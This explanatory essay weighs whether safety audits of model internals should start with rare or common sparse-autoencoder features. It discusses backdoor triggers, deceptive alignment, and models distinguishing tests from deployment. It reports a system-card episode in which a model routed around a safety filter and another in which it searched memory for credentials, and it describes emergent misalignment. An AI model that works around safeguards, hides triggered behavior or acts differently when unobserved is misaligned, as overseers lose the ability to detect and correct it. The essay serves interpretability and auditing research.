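# Should Safety Audits of Model Internals Start with Rare or Common Features?

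## What features are and how often they fire

A safety audit of model internals is a search inside a trained AI model for dangerous flaws that may not show up in its ordinary answers. The models at issue are large language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The auditor records the numbers the model computes as it reads and writes, and breaks them down into components called features. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that represents something, such as a city, a sarcastic tone, or a kind of programming error.

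A large model has millions of features, and an auditor can look closely at perhaps a few thousand, so the auditor has to choose where to start. One option is to start with rarely active features, because ordinary testing would probably have caught a flaw that appeared all the time. Another is to start with constantly active features, because they contribute to nearly everything the model writes and examples of them are easy to collect. A third is to ignore frequency and rank features by something else, such as how much training changed them or how much they change the output.

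Audits of this kind look mainly for backdoors, deception and dangerous capabilities. A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. Deception means the model misleads its users or overseers. A dangerous capability is a skill, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, which a model may have without displaying it. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found features related to all three in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They cautioned against reading much into this, because a model can represent the concept of lying without lying itself.

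Developers are best placed to do this work because they hold the model. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, examines the model's internals during coding work. In one episode, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model wrote that the filter was right, then planned to leave a gap where the user could add the setting later. As it wrote this plan, features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active, though the text mentioned none of those things. Anthropic took this to show only that the features tracked the model getting around a check, not that the model considered the workaround wrong.

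Outsiders can do the same with models whose weights are public. Wu and Che (2026) did so with five of them in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*. AI agents now do some of the work. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an investigator agent black-box tools, which only prompt a model and read its replies, and white-box tools, which read or alter its internals. An audit of internals is the white-box part. Flaws, like features, can be common or rare. Of the 14 kinds planted in the test models, some, like flattery, showed in many responses, while others, like a secret loyalty to a country, might surface only in specific contexts.

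### From neurons to features

A language model is a stack of layers. For every token, it keeps a long list of numbers (3,584 or 4,096 in the models Wu and Che used). Each layer uses the list to compute an update, then adds that update to the list. This running sum is called the residual stream. Its values at a given point are the model's activations there, and they can be pictured as an arrow in a space with several thousand dimensions.

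A neuron, an individual unit of a network, tends to respond to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews why this defeated attempts to interpret networks one neuron at a time. Researchers turned to directions instead. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the further the activations extend along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues found a direction that represents errors in code. It activates on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence.

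According to the superposition hypothesis, a model can hold more features than it has neurons, or dimensions, by storing them in almost perpendicular directions. A space of 4,000 dimensions can fit only 4,000 directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another, but vastly more that are almost perpendicular. Features stored this way barely disturb each other as long as few are active at once. Most current audits of internals assume both this hypothesis and the linear representation hypothesis, which says that features correspond to directions. Neither is settled, and Sharkey and colleagues cite models in which some concepts do not lie along straight lines.

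### The sparse autoencoder

If features overlap like this, an auditor needs a tool to separate them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Sharkey and colleagues call each entry a latent, to distinguish it from the feature it may or may not match.

In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, the first half of the SAE, the encoder, takes the activations **x** and computes one number for each latent *i*:

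$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here **w**ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are learned weights, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero, so a latent is either silent or active to some degree. The second half, the decoder, gives each latent a direction **d**ᵢ and adds the directions up in proportion to those numbers, plus a constant:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

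Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, on average over many tokens:

$$L = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes latent activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. The factor ‖**d**ᵢ‖, the length of the direction, prevents the SAE from reducing the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening directions to compensate.

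As a toy example, suppose that the model has two dimensions and the SAE has three latents, for French, poetry and tax law. Their directions have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart. The encoder weights equal the directions, all constants are zero, and λ is 0.1. Token A is plain French, with a true strength of 2. Token B is French poetry, with both features at a true strength of 2.

| Latent | Direction | Token A: **x** = (2, 0) | Token B: **x** = (1, 1.73) |
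|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Poetry | (−0.5, 0.87) | −1, so 0 | 1 |
| Tax law | (−0.5, −0.87) | −1, so 0 | −2, so 0 |

For token A, the decoder returns (2, 0), a perfect copy, so the loss is only the activity penalty, 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. For token B, the two active latents interfere, and each comes out at half its true strength. The decoder returns (0.5, 0.87), the squared error is 1, and the loss is 1.2. Three features can therefore fit into two dimensions, but only if usually no more than one is active at a time. With thousands of dimensions, the interference is much weaker.

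Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that other designs drop the penalty and keep only the *K* largest latents for each token. In the naming method they describe, a language model reads texts on which a latent is strongly active alongside texts on which it is not, and proposes what the first group has in common. Wu and Che sensibly treat such names as hypotheses that still need testing, which is one reason automatic labels do not solve the auditor's problem.

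The other reason is scale. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, about 65 percent of the latents were dead, meaning they never activated over a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million live ones. A person working full time and spending one minute on each would need about a century to look at them all.

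An auditor who already knows what to look for can train a probe, a simple classifier that detects one chosen property in the activations, instead of using the dictionary. Peng and colleagues discuss 113 such detection tasks on which classifiers built on SAE latents did no better than classifiers built directly on the activations. They argue that SAEs are useful because they can reveal concepts nobody had thought to specify. Auditors searching for hidden flaws often don't know what to specify, and in that case the order in which they inspect features matters.

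### Activation frequency

The activation frequency of a feature, also called its density, is the share of tokens on which it is active. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) gives the formula for a feature *f* over *N* sampled positions in a text:

$$\mathrm{freq}(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[a_f(x_i) > \epsilon\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the feature's activation *a* at position *i* exceeds a small threshold ε, and 0 otherwise. That paper sets ε to one millionth, so a very weak activation counts as much as a strong one.

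*N* must be large to catch rare features. The same paper samples 2,048 positions, which is enough for its purpose, but a feature active on 1 token in 100,000 has only about a 2 percent chance of appearing in that sample. An auditor would need to run the model on roughly ten billion tokens to collect ten examples of a feature active once in a billion tokens.

Where a number is needed, a rare feature is one active on fewer than 1 token in 100,000, and a common feature is one active on more than 1 in 1,000. The lower threshold is about where researchers already exclude features. For one set of SAEs, *ContextBench* (2025) discards latents active on less than 0.001 percent of tokens (1 in 100,000) as practically never on, and those above 2 percent as practically always on. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) keeps only features active at least 15 times in 2 million tokens,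 and acknowledges that this leaves out rare features that may be important. Much of what researchers know about how well features behave therefore comes from features that are not rare.

Many latents sit near or below that line. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports how often SAE latents for the model Gemma 2 9B were active over 10 million tokens. In the SAEs with 131,000 latents, an average of 30 percent of latents were active no more than 200 times, or 1 token in 50,000, and half of those were never active. In an SAE with 16,000 latents, only about 10 percent fell below 200. Larger dictionaries have more rare latents partly because they split concepts into narrower features. Templeton and colleagues found that a single San Francisco feature in their smallest SAE split into eleven narrower ones in their largest, each of which can easily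 be rarer than the original. A feature's rank by frequency therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary the auditor uses.

Whether a feature counts as rare depends even more on the reference text, the text in which the auditor counts how often it is active. For example, a hypothetical feature for searching a computer for a password or access key might be active on 40 of ten million tokens of web pages, or 1 in 250,000, which makes it rare. AI agents that repair software on their own often run into access restrictions, so in ten million tokens of their transcripts, the same feature in the same model might be active on 30,000 tokens, or 3 in 1,000, which makes it common.

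The same problem arises in real audits. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text that contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users, yet several features were active across a wide variety of prompts in that format. Counts from the training text alone would have been a poor guide to how often those features fire in daily use.

The choice of training text can even determine whether a latent exists. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, researchers trained two SAEs on the same small chat model, one using mostly web text and the other using real chatbot conversations. They then used latents from each to reconstruct the direction that controls whether the model refuses a request. One latent from the chat-trained SAE did about as well as 32 from the other. The researchers guess that harmful requests are too rare in web text for an SAE with only 32,768 latents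 to learn one for them.

Which features fire also depends on the version of the model. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) compares base models with the chat models made from them by further training, known as fine-tuning, using identical text. On the tokens where the two versions differed most (about 13 to 17 percent of the total, depending on the layer), only 10 to 50 percent of the features active in either version were active in both. Auditors should therefore recount feature frequencies after fine-tuning if their existing counts come from before it.

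### Frequency, strength, effect and harm

Arguments about where to start an audit often slide between how often a feature is active and three other quantities.

A feature's strength is how large its activation is when it is active. A feature can fire rarely but strongly. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is inactive on almost all text, but it was the strongest feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

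Effect is how much the output changes when someone removes the feature or turns it up. The direct test is ablation, in which researchers set the feature to zero, run the model again and compare the outputs. Because this takes a separate run for each feature at each token, Templeton and colleagues often began with attribution, which uses the model's gradients to quickly estimate what ablation would do. In one example, they asked the model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The features for California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five that mattered most to the answer, Sacramento, but ranked only 97th and 70th by strength. Eight of the top ten features by attribution were among the ten with the largest effect, compared with three of the ten strongest features. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, so the exact counts deserve little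 weight, but it does show that a feature can be strongly active and have little effect on the output.

Turning a feature up can even have the opposite effect from the one expected. In another episode from the Mythos Preview system card, the model was searching a running program's memory for login credentials while a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. When Anthropic turned the feature up, the model stopped, flagged the task as unsafe and refused, rather than becoming more reckless. Turning the feature down also ended the search, because the model then went about the task by ordinary means.

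Harm is what the changed output could do in the world, which recordings of activations don't show. Removing the California feature leads someone to get a quiz question wrong. When Templeton and colleagues increased the activation of a feature for scam emails, Claude 3 Sonnet wrote a scam email that it would normally have refused to write. How harmful that is depends on who is asking, how many people are asking and what tools the model can use, so the auditor has to judge it using information from outside the model.

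Two more invented features differ in how often they fire and how much they change the model's behavior. The first recognizes a backdoor trigger. It fires on one token in a billion, and when it does, the model hands over a customer database. The second is weakly active in every conversation and makes the model slightly more likely to agree with the user. Which does more harm depends on how often the trigger appears and how many people take the model's advice.

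## The case for inspecting rare features first

An auditor who starts with rare features hopes to find things like a backdoor trigger that fires on one token in a billion. The main arguments for starting there are that testing has already removed the common failures, that heavy use turns rare failures into daily events, and that anyone who hides a flaw doesn't want it to show up during tests. These are mostly reasons to expect dangerous behavior to be rare. The case also needs to show that rare behavior involves rare features, and this is its weakest part.

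### What testing leaves behind

Suppose a model misbehaves on a share *p* of inputs, and a developer tests it on *N* inputs picked independently and at random from the same source. Each test misses the flaw with probability 1 − *p*, so the flaw survives all of them with probability

$$P(\text{survives}) = (1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

A flaw that appears on average once in 1,000 tests has about a 0.005 percent chance of going undetected in 10,000 tests. For a flaw that appears once in 100,000 tests, the chance is about 90 percent. If a new model has 90 flaws of the first kind and 10 of the second, and its developer fixes every flaw the tests reveal, about nine flaws should remain. The chance that any of them is of the more common kind is about 0.4 percent.

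More testing can catch rarer failures, but some will still be too rare to show up. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test of this kind on about 1.3 million real past conversations, in which a new model answers in place of the old one. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. By the formula, a test of a million conversations would miss a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations about 90 percent of the time. OpenAI leaves failures like that to red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior) and other targeted work.

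The formula assumes that testers recognize the flaw whenever it appears. If they recognize only a share *d* of cases, the survival probability becomes (1 − *pd*)^*N*. Slight flattery, for example, could be present in every reply but noticed in only 1 in 100,000. It would then be just as likely to survive testing as an obvious flaw that appears in 1 reply in 100,000. So the flaws left after testing are rare or hard to recognize, and only the rare ones support the case for inspecting rare features first.

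The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use, but the usual tests fall short of both assumptions. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B generated one answer per request by choosing the most likely token at each step, 1.6 percent of the requests got a harmful reply. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74 percent had produced at least one. Wording also mattered. The same model's estimated chance of giving a harmful reply to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about 1 in 8 million, but one innocent-looking paraphrase raised it to 28 percent. Ten thousand tests built from a few hundred fixed prompts are therefore much less informative than ten thousand independent ones, and they miss more failures.

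### Rare failures at scale

People were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would have occurred about 2,500 times a day, and a failure at OpenAI's limit of 1 in 200,000 would have occurred about 12,500 times. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, accordingly expect events that developers never observed to become prominent after release.

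Nobody can run a billion tests for each worry, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare behavior from small samples. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from what they call the elicitation probability of a query, which is the chance that one randomly sampled reply to it shows the bad behavior. A query can have an elicitation probability of 0.001 and look perfectly safe when someone tries it once. They convert each probability *p* into a score,

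$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores in the test set:

$$\log \tfrac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

Here ψₙ is the score that only 1 query in *n* exceeds, and *a* and *b* are the fitted constants. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as record floods. Extending the line gives a forecast for the worst query in a much larger set.

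For example, if the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1 percent and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 percent, then on this line −log *p* shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is about 5 percent for the worst query in 10,000 and about 13 percent for the worst in 100,000. A developer who had tried only 1,000 queries, once each, might well not have seen the behavior at all.

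Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their settings for this task, 72 percent did, and 34 percent of the forecasts were too low. They never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, and they assumed that users after release would ask the same kinds of questions as the testers. The forecasts therefore provide little information about real attackers, who adapt.

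Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied much rarer events in much smaller models, with one to four layers. They tested methods for estimating how often a random input makes the model produce a particular token. They first measured the true rates by running about 4.3 billion inputs, and chose tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model. With so few runs, plain sampling nearly always gives an estimate of zero.

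Their most accurate methods used importance sampling. The tester draws inputs from a skewed source in which the event is more common, then scales each hit down to undo the skew. If a word that causes the failure appears in one input in a million, the tester can sample from inputs where it appears half the time and count each hit as 0.000001 / 0.5, or two millionths. A hundred samples yield about 50 hits, so the average is about one in a million, which is the true rate.

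The skewed source is hard to find. Parulekar and Liu (2026) reran the same benchmark in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found that for the rarest tokens the search often turned up no triggering input, so the estimate fell to zero. Their alternative works on the model's activations and breaks one very unlikely event into a chain of likelier steps, much as six successive 1-in-10 events make a one-in-a-million event. Angell and colleagues got their skewed source by altering the target model's activations to make it less safe, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) devote more of their sampling to partial replies that seem to be heading toward the failure, without altering the model.

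These estimators make the danger of rare behavior much more concrete than multiplication alone does. But someone has to first specify the bad output or a judge that recognizes it. The estimators don't find flaws that nobody has thought of, which auditors of internals hope to find by inspecting features.

### Flaws that someone hides

Someone who deliberately plants a flaw in a model can choose when it appears, and will choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to type. A string of eight random lowercase letters is one of about 209 billion possibilities, so ordinary testing has practically no chance of hitting it.

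A model might also hide a flaw that nobody planted. Deceptive alignment is the hypothetical case of a model that behaves well while it appears to be in training and pursues other goals afterward. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that acts normally until it detects that the year is 2032. At least one model can already tell tests from real use. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled almost 100 percent of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real user traffic. This result is not evidence that the model uses the ability to hide anything.

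The survival formula does not work for a hidden flaw, because the failure rate during testing is no longer connected to the rate in use. The 2032 model could pass a trillion tests and then fail constantly. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, argues that even a capable deceptive model would occasionally mistake a test for real use, and so would act catastrophically under test more often than an honest model, though still very rarely. An estimator sensitive enough to detect this small difference could tell the two apart without anyone finding the input that triggers the failure. The Center acknowledged that its own methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling.

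An auditor looking for hidden flaws has a reason to inspect features that are rare *in tests*, some of which may be very common elsewhere. For example, a feature that detects the year 2032 would be rare in text from 2026 but active all the time in 2032.

### Dark matter

Even an auditor who wants to start with rare features may not have the right ones to inspect. In an essay in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah suggested that most features in a large model may be too rare for current tools to extract. His argument is a rough estimate rather than a measurement, and Anthropic asked readers to treat the updates like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

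Anthropic's largest SAE found roughly 13 million features, some of which stood for neighborhoods of San Francisco. But Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there, and Chris Olah estimated that each neighborhood must have at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks. If each of these has a feature, the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE found, or more than a billion, and the missing ones are correspondingly rarer. Olah also pointed out that Claude could identify him, though the SAE was a long way from having a feature for him. He compared the SAE to a telescope that picks up the brightest stars first, and the features it misses to dark matter, which astronomers know only by its influence.

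A sparse autoencoder (SAE) would miss rare features partly because its training loss is averaged over tokens, so a latent that removes an error of 1 on one token in a billion improves the loss by only a billionth. The Alignment Research Center also argues that if catastrophic inputs are rare, the SAE's training text probably contains none, and a feature for lethality might be almost useless for reconstructing ordinary activity.

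It is uncertain how much of the gap consists of rare features. Later researchers used "dark matter" slightly differently, to mean the part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a simple linear formula can predict about half of that error from the activations, and that larger SAEs mostly do poorly on the same passages as smaller ones. Both findings would be surprising if the error consisted entirely of rare features that larger SAEs gradually pick up. These findings don't refute Olah, since sufficiently rare features would barely affect the average error.

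Olah added in passing that the rare features are "less important, since they're uncommon". That is right for explaining a model's typical behavior, but an auditor also needs to consider how much harm a feature could do. If the 2.5 billion daily messages each led to a reply of 100 tokens, a feature active on one token in a billion would fire 250 times a day. If the model handed over a customer database each time, the feature would be important despite being rare.

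On balance, the dark matter argument still weakens the case for inspecting rare features first. If Olah is right, the rarest latents in the dictionary are only the rarest that the SAE learned, and the trigger may well be rarer. One response is to train SAEs specifically on rare concepts.

### From rare behavior to rare feature

Suppose that a model recommends the wrong dose of a drug only when the text is in French, concerns medication, and comes from someone who claims to be a doctor. If each of these three features is active on 1 token in 100, and they are independent, all three coincide on one token in a million. The behavior is rare, but every feature behind it is common by the threshold of 1 in 1,000, and an auditor who started with the rarest features would reach them near the end. The Alignment Research Center gives a more extreme example, in which a catastrophe requires 20 features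 at once, each active 1 percent of the time, for a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ if they are independent. Real features tend to occur together (doctors often talk about medication, for example), so these estimates can be far too low, but a behavior can still be much rarer than the features that cause it.

A defender of starting with rare features can reply that the model must combine the three cues somewhere, and that the combination may have its own direction in a later layer, active on one token in a million. But the cues can also add up in the model's final scoring without any single feature representing the combination. Suppose the right dose normally leads the wrong one by 5 points, and each cue adds 2 points to the wrong one. Two cues add only 4 points, so the right dose stays ahead, but three add 6 and the wrong dose wins.

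There is some evidence that rare outputs can arise this way. Besides importance sampling, Wu and Hilton tried a method that never looks for a triggering input. It takes the model's final activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two parts, and pairs every first part with every second part as if they were independent. This turns *n* real activations into *n*² artificial ones, and the method counts how many would produce the rare token. It beat plain sampling but not importance sampling, so recombined pieces of ordinary activity carry some information about rare outputs. Parulekar and Liu found that this method overestimates the probability, especially for the rarest tokens, and suspect that the two parts are not independent. These results come from tiny models and single tokens, so they show only that the mechanism is possible.

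Angell and colleagues describe another route to harmful answers, in much larger models. They sent the same request thousands of times. The same features were active on the request each time, and random sampling of the reply's tokens determined whether the model refused or gave a harmful answer. To make harmful answers more likely, they shifted the activations along a single general direction that governs refusal, rather than looking for a separate rare feature behind each request.

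The arguments from testing and from scale therefore apply only to behavior. They are good reasons to estimate rare failures and to distrust a clean test record, but not to sort features by frequency. The argument from intent is stronger. A planted flaw has to appear reliably when the trigger is present and stay off otherwise, so the model needs a dependable way to recognize the trigger. If the trigger is an odd string, a feature that detects it will be rare in almost any text. An attacker who expects auditors to look for rare features can instead use a combination of common cues, like the French-speaking doctor, though this will occasionally set the flaw off by accident. For a model that hides its own flaw, the cue may be that nobody is testing it, which is rare in a test set but true of nearly every conversation after release.

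## The case for inspecting common features first

When a flaw survives testing because nobody recognizes it, such as slight flattery in every reply, the features behind it are probably common, and an auditor who started with the rarest features would reach them last. The case for starting with common features is that they influence most of what a model writes, supply plenty of examples, are few enough to inspect in full, and serve many behaviors, so one fault can spread widely. The last argument has the most striking evidence, but that evidence concerns how far a feature's influence reaches rather than how often the feature is active.

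### Reach, examples and numbers

If a feature active in every conversation led the model to endorse a user's mistake in 1 reply in 1,000, it would cause 2.5 million bad replies a day at ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of 2.5 billion messages a day. A one-in-a-million failure would cause 2,500. Most of the 2.5 million replies would do little harm, so together they could do more or less harm than a stolen customer database.

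The effects of common features are also easier to measure. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether removing a feature lowers the share of flattering replies from 55 to 50 percent. The usual statistical standards require about 1,600 replies with the feature intact and 1,600 with it removed. If the feature is active on 1 token in 1,000, the auditor needs about 1.6 million tokens of text to find 1,600 places to run the test. That rises to 160 million tokens if the feature is active on 1 token in 100,000, and to 1.6 trillion if it is active on 1 in a billion. The auditor could instead turn a rare feature on artificially, but that would show its effects in places where it doesn't normally occur.

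The number of common latents has a ceiling, because the frequencies of all the latents in a dictionary add up to the average number active on a token. If that average is *K*, then for any frequency *t*

$$\#\{i : \mathrm{freq}(i) > t\} < \frac{K}{t}$$

In Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. Fewer than 3,000 of the roughly 12 million live latents in the largest SAE can therefore be active on more than 10 percent of tokens, and an auditor could inspect them all. By the same calculation, up to 300,000 could be active on more than 1 token in 1,000. The true number may be much smaller, but an auditor can only be sure of completing the inspection for the very densest latents.

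### What dense latents do

A latent is usually called dense if it is active on more than 10 percent of tokens, which is 100 times the threshold for a common feature. Until recently, it was unclear whether dense latents reflected anything in the model. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), in research notes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, explain how SAE training allows them. One popular penalty increases with the number of latents active on each token, which controls only the latents' average frequency. In a dictionary of 1,000 latents with an average frequency of 1 percent, every latent could be active on 1 percent of tokens, or ten could be active on 50 percent and the other 990 on about 0.5 percent. The penalty is the same either way, so dense latents can appear whenever they help reconstruction.

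In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the model. They started with an SAE for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They erased the directions of its dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. As a control, they instead erased the directions of an equal number of latents that were not dense, and the new SAE learned plenty of dense ones. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. If the training procedure alone produced dense latents, it should have produced them from the remaining activations in the first test too. So a small part of the residual stream seems to carry signals on a large share of tokens.

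Many dense latents come in pairs that point in almost opposite directions. A latent's activation cannot fall below zero, so an SAE needs two latents to describe a quantity that can be positive or negative. Sun and colleagues score each latent *i* by its best opposite partner *j*:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(\mathbf{w}_i, \mathbf{w}_j)\,\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j)$$

Here **w** and **d** are a latent's encoder weights and decoder direction. The cosine is −1 for exactly opposite directions, so a perfect pair scores (−1) × (−1) = 1. Most latents active on more than 30 percent of tokens scored above 0.9. An auditor can inspect each pair as a single item, which shortens the list. Activation frequency is also a slightly odd measure for such a pair, because the underlying quantity has some value on every token, just as every day has a temperature, and the frequency reflects only how often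 that value passes a threshold.

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents they could explain into six classes.

| Class | What the latents track | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Activity along the latent's direction correlates with that distance |
| Context-binding | The topic under discussion, which differs from text to text | Strengthening one latent of a pair moves the model's writing toward its current topic |
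| Nullspace | For at least one pair, the model's confidence in its next token | Removing the pair changes how widely the model spreads its predictions |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens a latent most promotes, or most suppresses, share that letter |
| Meaningful-word | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Part-of-speech tags predict when the latent is active |
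| Principal-component | The direction in which activations vary most | One opposite pair lines up closely with it |

The last layer had 21 dense alphabet latents, which made up 20 percent of its dense latents. It therefore had about 105 dense latents in a dictionary of 16,384. Even if all 26 layers had as many, the total would be about 2,700, and an auditor who can inspect a few thousand latents could inspect them all.

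Context-binding latents are hard to label because their meaning changes from text to text. One pair in layer 12 separated casino facts from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model with each latent by adding its direction to the activations while the model wrote. Another language model then judged which latent's example passages the output resembled. The judgment was inconclusive in about 4 percent of cases when the passages came from the same text, and in 71 percent when they came from other texts. Automatic labeling usually relies on examples from many documents, and a label made that way would miss what this pair does.

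Nullspace latents made up 40 percent of the dense latents in the last layer. Their directions have little direct effect on which token the model predicts, and removing some of them barely changed the confidence of its predictions, so their role is partly unknown. Overall, Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents. They suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of rarer features.

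*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) lists six latents that are even harder to interpret. They come from public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, and each is active on more than 90 percent of tokens. One, active on almost 97 percent, has an automatic label about climate change. Another, active on about 94 percent, has a label about accountability and oversight in institutions, which could easily mislead a safety auditor. These two labels must be wrong or badly incomplete, but that doesn't mean the latents do nothing. A latent that tracked position in a paragraph might get an equally strange label if the examples that activated it most strongly happened to share a topic.

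Smith and colleagues found that the more often a latent in their SAEs for Gemma 2 9B was active, the less interpretable it tended to be. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that almost no latent in a high-frequency band had a clear interpretation, though Boltz-1 predicts the structure of biological molecules, so this result may not apply to language models. Having many examples of a common feature therefore helps an auditor measure what it does much more than it helps them identify what it represents.

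### Weighting interpretability by frequency

Smith and colleagues still argue that common latents should count for more when researchers judge a dictionary. The usual test of a latent's automatic label is whether a language model can use it to guess how active the latent is on new passages. The latent's score *s* is the rank correlation between the guesses and the true values, so 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. Researchers traditionally average the scores of all *M* latents equally. Google DeepMind's team recommends also reporting an average that weights each latent by its activation frequency *p*:

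$$S_{\text{uniform}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} s_i \qquad\qquad S_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

They illustrate the difference with a deliberately bad dictionary. Suppose the activations have 4,000 dimensions and the dictionary has 100,000 latents. Of these, 96,000 each respond to one particular pair of neighboring tokens, such as "of the", and score 1. The other 4,000 are active on every token, do all the reconstruction, and score 0. The uniform average is 0.96, which looks excellent. But on any given token, at most one of the latents with a clear meaning is active, alongside 4,000 that nobody understands. The weighted average is therefore at most 1/4,001, or about 0.0002.

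The uniform average is clearly misleading here, and somewhat misleading for ordinary dictionaries too. An audit that weighted latents by frequency would inspect the most frequent ones first, because understanding one of them explains more of the activity on a typical token. However, a backdoor detector active on one token in a billion gets almost no weight, so the score would hardly change even if the dictionary represented it completely wrongly. Smith and colleagues propose the weighted average for comparing dictionaries, and it suits that purpose better than a search for hidden flaws.

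They also tried to remove dense latents with a penalty that grows with the square of each latent's frequency. This largely eliminated latents active on more than about 10 percent of tokens and made reconstruction slightly worse. An auditor should be wary of using an SAE trained this way to decide what is common, because the retraining test by Sun and colleagues suggests that the dense signals are still in the model and that the SAE may represent them with several less frequent latents.

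### One feature, many behaviors

If many behaviors rely on the same feature, training that strengthens the feature for one behavior can change the others. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad examples in one narrow area makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by training OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code.

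In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced emergent misalignment by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, using 6,000 examples for each. They then asked each model 44 unrelated questions and counted the answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. One question asked for ten ways to make money quickly. GPT-4o originally suggested freelance work and selling valuables, but after training on bad car-maintenance advice it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Models trained on correct advice did not become misaligned.

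To find out why, Wang and colleagues used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on the middle layer of the base model. They picked 1,000 latents whose average activation had risen strongly after the bad training, steered the original GPT-4o with each, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving the model mostly coherent. The strongest was a "toxic persona" latent. In web text, it activates most on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats, on prompts that tell the model to play a character without rules. Several of the other nine concern sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

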